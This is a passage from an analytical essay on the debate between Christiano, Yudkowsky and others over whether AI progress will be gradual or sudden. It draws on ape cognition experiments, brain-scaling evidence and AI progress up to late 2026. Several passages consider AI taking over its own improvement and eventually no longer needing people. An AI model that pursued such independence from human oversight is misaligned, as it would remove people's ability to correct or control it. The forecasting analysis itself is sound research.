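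He expected Christiano to cite the rarity of jumps in other technologies, but thought people build AI differently. Engineers understand the parts of a bridge or an engine because they designed them. In machine learning, an automatic procedure adjusts the network and people contribute mainly high-level ideas, so they may not notice that an important one is missing. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper. If a new idea is more useful when more computing power is available, finding it late produces a bigger jump than finding it early.

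Ngo also worried about what he called capabilities misspecification. Developers may want general usefulness but have no way to measure it, so they may train their systems on tasks they can score instead. The wider abilities would then be a by-product, as they were in human evolution. Christiano had conceded that what gets optimised can shift abruptly within a single training run, but said that nothing similar happens across the field. Ngo found this plausible as a description of the past but expected it to become less true as systems generalised more widely.

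Shah replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which was about what evolution was selecting for rather than how well it optimises. Even if people were no better at optimising than evolution is, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness. He also thought that clumsy research should make jumps rarer, since producing something like a nuclear weapon takes real understanding. Ngo answered that people are capable of breakthroughs but may look in the wrong place for years while computing power accumulates.

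Shah's correction is fair, and it considerably weakens the *Perceptrons* example. It has less effect on capabilities misspecification, which is itself about what developers select for. If they can only select for a rough substitute for usefulness, the third step in Christiano's argument is only roughly true.

### Testing apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known experiment on whether culture or general intelligence sets humans apart, reported in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human thinking differs from that of other apes mainly because children have special skills for learning from the people around them. On this view, children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, and the rest of human cognition develops from there. If this is right, children too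 young for school should beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should do better on both.

The team gave the same set of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social ones involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else sees or intends. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days.

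| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Pointing to the cup with the reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

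The averages fit the cultural hypothesis closely, but the social result depends heavily on one task. That task, copying a demonstration, consisted of three trials and made up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The children also did better on all three causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

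Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, criticised this experiment and eight similar ones. Only the apes sat behind bars or mesh. The children had grown up with people who pointed at things and handed them objects, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. The children were recruited through advertisements their parents answered, whereas researchers took whatever apes were available. The children were two years old, and the apes were between three and twenty-one. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds that researchers often play with children before testing them but seldom with apes.

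Some of these problems should have lowered the apes' scores on every task, yet the chimpanzees did about as well as the children on the physical ones. Upbringing is a more serious concern, because it would mostly affect the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They reported that earlier work had found no clear difference between apes dealing with humans and apes dealing with their own species, and that the apes they tested were bolder than the children.

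The equal scores of children and chimpanzees on physical tasks may also be weak evidence that their general intelligence is similar. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that baboons and macaques do about as well as apes on the same tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, which have far smaller brains. If ravens and chimpanzees score nearly the same on these tests, the tests are unlikely to reveal a modest difference in general intelligence between a chimpanzee and a child.

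Apes have cultures. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, describe this as largely settled, though researchers still disagree about what makes human culture different and how well captive apes represent wild ones. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe rival "individual cognition" accounts of the difference between human and ape culture, in which people built richer cultures because each person had become more intelligent. These accounts would fit Yudkowsky's position better than the cultural hypothesis does.

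### Why language models might not repeat the transition

If the cultural hypothesis is right, human ancestors at first had little culture to learn from, so they gained little by being good at learning from others. As long as they were bad at it, little culture could build up. Once culture and the ability to learn from others began to grow, each made the other more valuable, so a modest improvement in the brain could lead to a large change.

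Language models start outside this loop. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so any improvement in their ability to learn from it helps immediately. That amount also stays roughly the same from one model to the next. This fits Christiano's argument well, since the pressure to make use of culture is there from the beginning. It is also a concrete version of the objection that language was a one-time gain. But the reasoning depends on people writing most of what the models learn from. If AIs come to contribute much of the world's new knowledge, each generation will inherit more from the last, and something like the human loop could start again. A model's ability to use what it reads might also improve in jumps, even if the text it learns from changes gradually.

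In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related analogy. According to the analogy, training will create something inside an AI that outpaces the training process, just as evolution built human minds that then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had once found it fairly compelling that AIs would take off because humans had. He changed his mind after looking at the details, because he thought the human takeoff was partly due to a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would lack that factor but said they would have others. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", he said, whereas people could run more and more of an AI. He compared this to communication between humans, "but squared".

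Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a neural network by giving it more computing power after training. That was a reasonable point in 2021, but newer models use extra computing time to work through harder problems, which strengthens Yudkowsky's answer. But his answer is a better argument for fast progress than for a sudden jump, because developers can add computing power gradually.

Yudkowsky also repeated his view from 2013 that the big thresholds are not all in the past, and expected AI to have some that nobody could yet name. Ngo thought people would smooth these out by doing whatever the AIs still could not. He suggested that early humans, who had no such help, would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them. Yudkowsky accepted that people would fill the gaps for a while, but expected this to result in ordinary industries with one step done by AI,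 and little economic growth, until an AI no longer needed the people.

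## Is the gap due to size or to algorithms, and what follows for AI?

Yudkowsky had argued since 2013 that better algorithms made larger brains worth having. In a written discussion with him and Christiano in September 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would change if the gap between chimpanzees and humans was mostly due to brain size. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways". He said intelligence would be less dangerous by default if human ancestors had kept adding more of the same and got predictably more of the same returns.

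This is a large concession, but it depends on the returns having been predictable, which neuron counts cannot establish.

Christiano then guessed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "primarily about brain size / neuron count / cortical neuron count", a position Yudkowsky had thought too odd to attribute to him. He said this might include algorithmic improvements that tend to come with larger brains and resemble earlier ones in primates.

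Cotra looked for a calculation behind Yudkowsky's claim that an increase in size alone would have evolved faster, and found none. She thought selection for general intelligence might have been fairly weak, in which case a larger brain could easily have taken a few million years to evolve. Yudkowsky had no calculation ready. He mentioned the disputed expansion of the prefrontal cortex and recent genetic changes, which he admitted might concern motivation rather than thinking, but his main evidence came from other animals.

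### Elephants, dinosaurs and birds

Yudkowsky asked why elephants, with brains three to four times as heavy as ours, are not generally intelligent. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, published in Nautilus, Herculano-Houzel describes counting an elephant's neurons. She had predicted about 3 billion in the cortex if the brain was built like a rodent's, and 62 billion if it was built like a primate's. Her team found 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in humans and roughly 7.4 billion in chimpanzees. The whole elephant brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had studied the brain evidence years earlier, used these figures in a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky and suggested that the giant cerebellum controls the trunk.

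The elephant is therefore a counterexample to the idea that ability follows the total number of neurons, but it fits the idea that ability follows the number in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel expected humans to lead in cortical neurons before she did the count, so she didn't make up this explanation afterwards to fit the result. Still, a theory in which only some neurons matter is partly about how a brain is organised.

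Yudkowsky also objected that if adding synapses, or connections between neurons, were enough, elephants should have added them. Elephants already support huge heads and brains, so the extra synapses would take a much smaller share of their energy than of our ancestors'.

Shulman replied that intelligence may do less for an elephant's reproductive success. In people, he said, IQ might correlate with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists but only 0.2 for simple manual work. If the figure for elephants were 0.05 or 0.1, they would gain four to ten times less from intelligence than humans. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use grows with roughly the two-thirds or three-quarters power of body mass, so an elephant uses 12 to 16 times as much energy. On these guesses, extra brain tissue would still bring an elephant somewhat more benefit than a human for the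 same share of its energy. Shulman said that such explanations "still are not fully satisfying".

Yudkowsky made the same argument about large dinosaurs, which could have supported bigger brains long before apes existed. Shulman noted that if dinosaurs were cold-blooded, they had about a tenth of the energy of a mammal the same size. Christiano thought that elephants would probably have become highly intelligent within 100 million years or so, and dinosaurs within a few hundred million, if faster lineages had not done so first. He thought primates had beaten birds to it "by a hair".

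Christiano cited birds and primates, whose brains he believed had grown unusually fast. He inferred that whatever made larger brains worthwhile must have appeared well before humans split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky answered that this pattern was what one would expect if algorithms mattered most. If size mattered most, he argued, brains should have grown fastest in the biggest animals or those with the most food.

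Shulman suggested a third possibility, that tighter packing of neurons raised the returns on brain size without any better algorithm. Birds, like primates, pack their neurons tightly, which also gives signals less distance to travel. This possibility weakens Yudkowsky's inference.

### Where the two positions meet

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for algorithmic innovation between dinosaurs and humans but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require a major innovation after the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He said natural selection is gradual enough that 95% of what gave human ancestors their advantage over dinosaurs should already have been present in that ancestor. He still expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry as brains grew, because he doubted that the ancestor's design would scale so well without them.

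Christiano was open to a recent change as large as the one from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind the GPT models. He asked only that Yudkowsky accept about ten similar changes further back. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent changes and 243 earlier ones. Christiano first said "sure", then decided that 27 recent changes of that size were implausible. By then the disagreement had shifted from size versus algorithms to how many recent changes there had been and how much each had mattered. Yudkowsky said he would value a study that dated the mutations in brain-related genes.

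The next day Cotra asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky still expected a major innovation in AI's future. If the decisive change in evolution came long before humans, its counterpart in AI might be the invention of neural networks in the 1960s, or of backpropagation, the standard way of training them, in the 1980s. Yudkowsky can still expect small changes in algorithms to have large effects, but the chimpanzee comparison no longer gives him a separate reason to expect one great discovery.

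### Extrapolating from people to chimpanzees

Christiano had come to take the size explanation more seriously after a rough extrapolation. People with larger brains score slightly higher on cognitive tests. He extended that trend down to a chimpanzee's brain size and got a score about 4 standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He thought this was about right for a chimpanzee, given modest human adaptations for culture.

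He didn't show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. For illustration, we can assume round numbers for average brain volume of 1,350 cubic centimetres in humans and 390 in chimpanzees, with a standard deviation of 130 among humans. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for errors in the tests, and said that removing other influences might lower it.

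If ability rises linearly with brain volume, the chimpanzee's volume is (1,350 − 390)/130, or 7.4, standard deviations below the human average. Multiplying by a correlation of 0.3 puts its ability 2.2 standard deviations below average. If each doubling of volume adds the same amount of ability, the gap is measured in logarithms. It is ln(1,350/390), or 1.24, and one standard deviation near the human average is about 130/1,350, or 0.096. The chimpanzee is then 12.9 standard deviations below average in volume and 3.9 in ability.

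| Correlation | Straight line: deficit in standard deviations (IQ) | Logarithm: deficit in standard deviations (IQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 (78) | 2.6 (61) |
| 0.3 | 2.2 (67) | 3.9 (42) |
| 0.4 | 3.0 (56) | 5.2 (23) |

Christiano's figure is close to the logarithmic result for 0.3, but data on people can't show that the logarithmic curve is the right one. The two curves differ by only about one IQ point for someone whose brain volume is 2 standard deviations below average, and the difference becomes large only at volumes far below those of healthy adults.

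Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains rather than scaled-down ones. A person with enough brain damage is in a coma and cannot compete with any primate. Christiano accepted the general point but replied that his estimate still corresponded to an enormous difference.

He is right that a weak correlation among people doesn't rule out a large effect of size between species. The check can't go much further, because nobody can place a chimpanzee on the human IQ scale to see whether it falls where the curve predicts. Brain size may also vary among people for different reasons than it varies between species.

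### What linear scaling leaves open

Three relations are easy to confuse in this debate: how the number of neurons grows with brain mass, how ability grows with the number of neurons, and how impact grows with ability. Linear neuronal scaling describes only the first. No one has shown that ability is proportional to the number of neurons or that impact is proportional to ability, and human history suggests that impact is not proportional to ability.

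The finding is therefore compatible with both continuous and discontinuous views. Rohin Shah summarised Yudkowsky as believing that humans have an underlying driver of impact that chimpanzees lack entirely, with nothing in between. Such a threshold could exist in brains made of identical neurons, since adding more neurons might take an animal past it. Algorithmic differences can also be modest. Christiano thought that LSTMs with ongoing fixes were only about a factor of three behind transformers, the field's most famous innovation, at language modelling.

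Even if the returns to size are smooth, they can arrive quickly. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) multiplied by the amount of training data, so tripling both takes nine times as much computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a ninefold increase takes about 16 months. The threefold increase in neurons between the last common ancestor and modern humans took more than six million years. Parameters are not equivalent to neurons, but AI can evidently grow by a similar proportion before most institutions have had time to react.

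The takeoff Christiano himself described could be even faster. In one version, AI output doubles every year until AI takes over improving itself, then doubles in six months, then three, and so on. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings together would take one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months). He thought the most extreme version unlikely, but no step in it requires a sudden discovery.

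### The 2021 tests and the record since

Yudkowsky said during the exchange that if GPT-style systems stopped improving and needed an architectural innovation to get much further, he would take it as evidence that humans differ in kind from the last common ancestor. Christiano thought this standard was silly because GPT-3 already differed from GPT-2 in small ways. Yudkowsky replied that such small changes did not count, but that transformers did. He declined to say what else would count because he did not want to help anyone build more capable AI.

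Models have kept improving as they have grown. Yudkowsky had said that he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 did well on benchmarks but seemed little smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep tracking the benchmarks, and GPT-4 was plainly better in conversation. Epoch AI reports that training compute among the leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, with performance improving throughout.

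Since September 2024, however, the fastest progress has come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Developers train them with more reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning models differ in how developers train and run them, but not necessarily in their architecture. Christiano can argue that the older approach never stalled, while Yudkowsky can argue that making models bigger was not enough to produce the faster trend.

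Shulman proposed a more precise test. He said he would accept Yudkowsky's view if progress on programming or on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, showed "huge kinks". These would have to come from a local discovery much more important than the transformer, not from larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his own view, but thought a discovery no bigger than the transformer could cause them.

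Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the best evidence on this. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines in which reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

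So there was a kink in roughly the subjects Shulman named. But developers were also spending more on reinforcement learning and on computing power for answering questions, and the study can't separate the effects of this spending from those of the new method. The evidence doesn't meet a strict reading of Shulman's test, though it comes closer to meeting Yudkowsky's looser version.

A second possible kink came in spring 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on the company's version of the index than its predecessor had two months earlier, according to a rough reading of a graph in *Over eight months of progress in two*. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the model was roughly four months ahead of the trend. Shulman's example of a drastic jump, in 2021, was ten years of progress in one year.

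Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that a theorem-proving system solved all 12 Putnam problems in December 2025, eight of them within the exam time. The median human score was 2 out of 120, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also records his and Yudkowsky's forecasts of whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard that year, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do. Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but he did not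 miss a sudden jump in ability.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with gradualism. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counted the release among the biggest events in the history of mathematics. Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of a conjecture from 1859 that is central to the study of prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone had asked him, the evening before he heard the news, whether such a proof was still several years away.

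Surprise alone is weak evidence of a jump in ability. A theorem is either proved or not, so a system that improves steadily will seem to leap when it gets past the last obstacle. But one of OpenAI's results can be compared numerically with earlier progress. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n raised to some power, and the new method lowered that power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering it by thousandths. AI Impacts measures a jump by the years of progress it represents at the earlier rate, which in this case comes to centuries.

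It is a jump in what mathematicians know, however, and a smaller rise in the AI's ability, even a gradual one, could have caused it by bringing a new approach within reach. Christiano had expected jumps mainly in fields that attracted little effort. He estimated that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go, where earlier investment had been small. Low investment explains the jump in mathematics less well, because AI companies had been targeting that field.

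The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

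This partly fits both men's views. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that software would matter more and more relative to hardware as AI approached human level, and that this would probably be visible early. Christiano thought it very likely that people would use AI mostly to improve hardware and software, and a doubling of the pace resembles the first step in his sequence. The doubling also happened while AI still needed people, which fits his view that weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones arrive.

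A doubling is much smaller than the sudden change from almost no self-improvement to very fast self-improvement that Yudkowsky considered possible. But he had never predicted sharp kinks within a few years, only that they would become more likely near the end. Shah noted at the time that the two views agree on so much until the final transition that there may be no bet between them that could be settled earlier.
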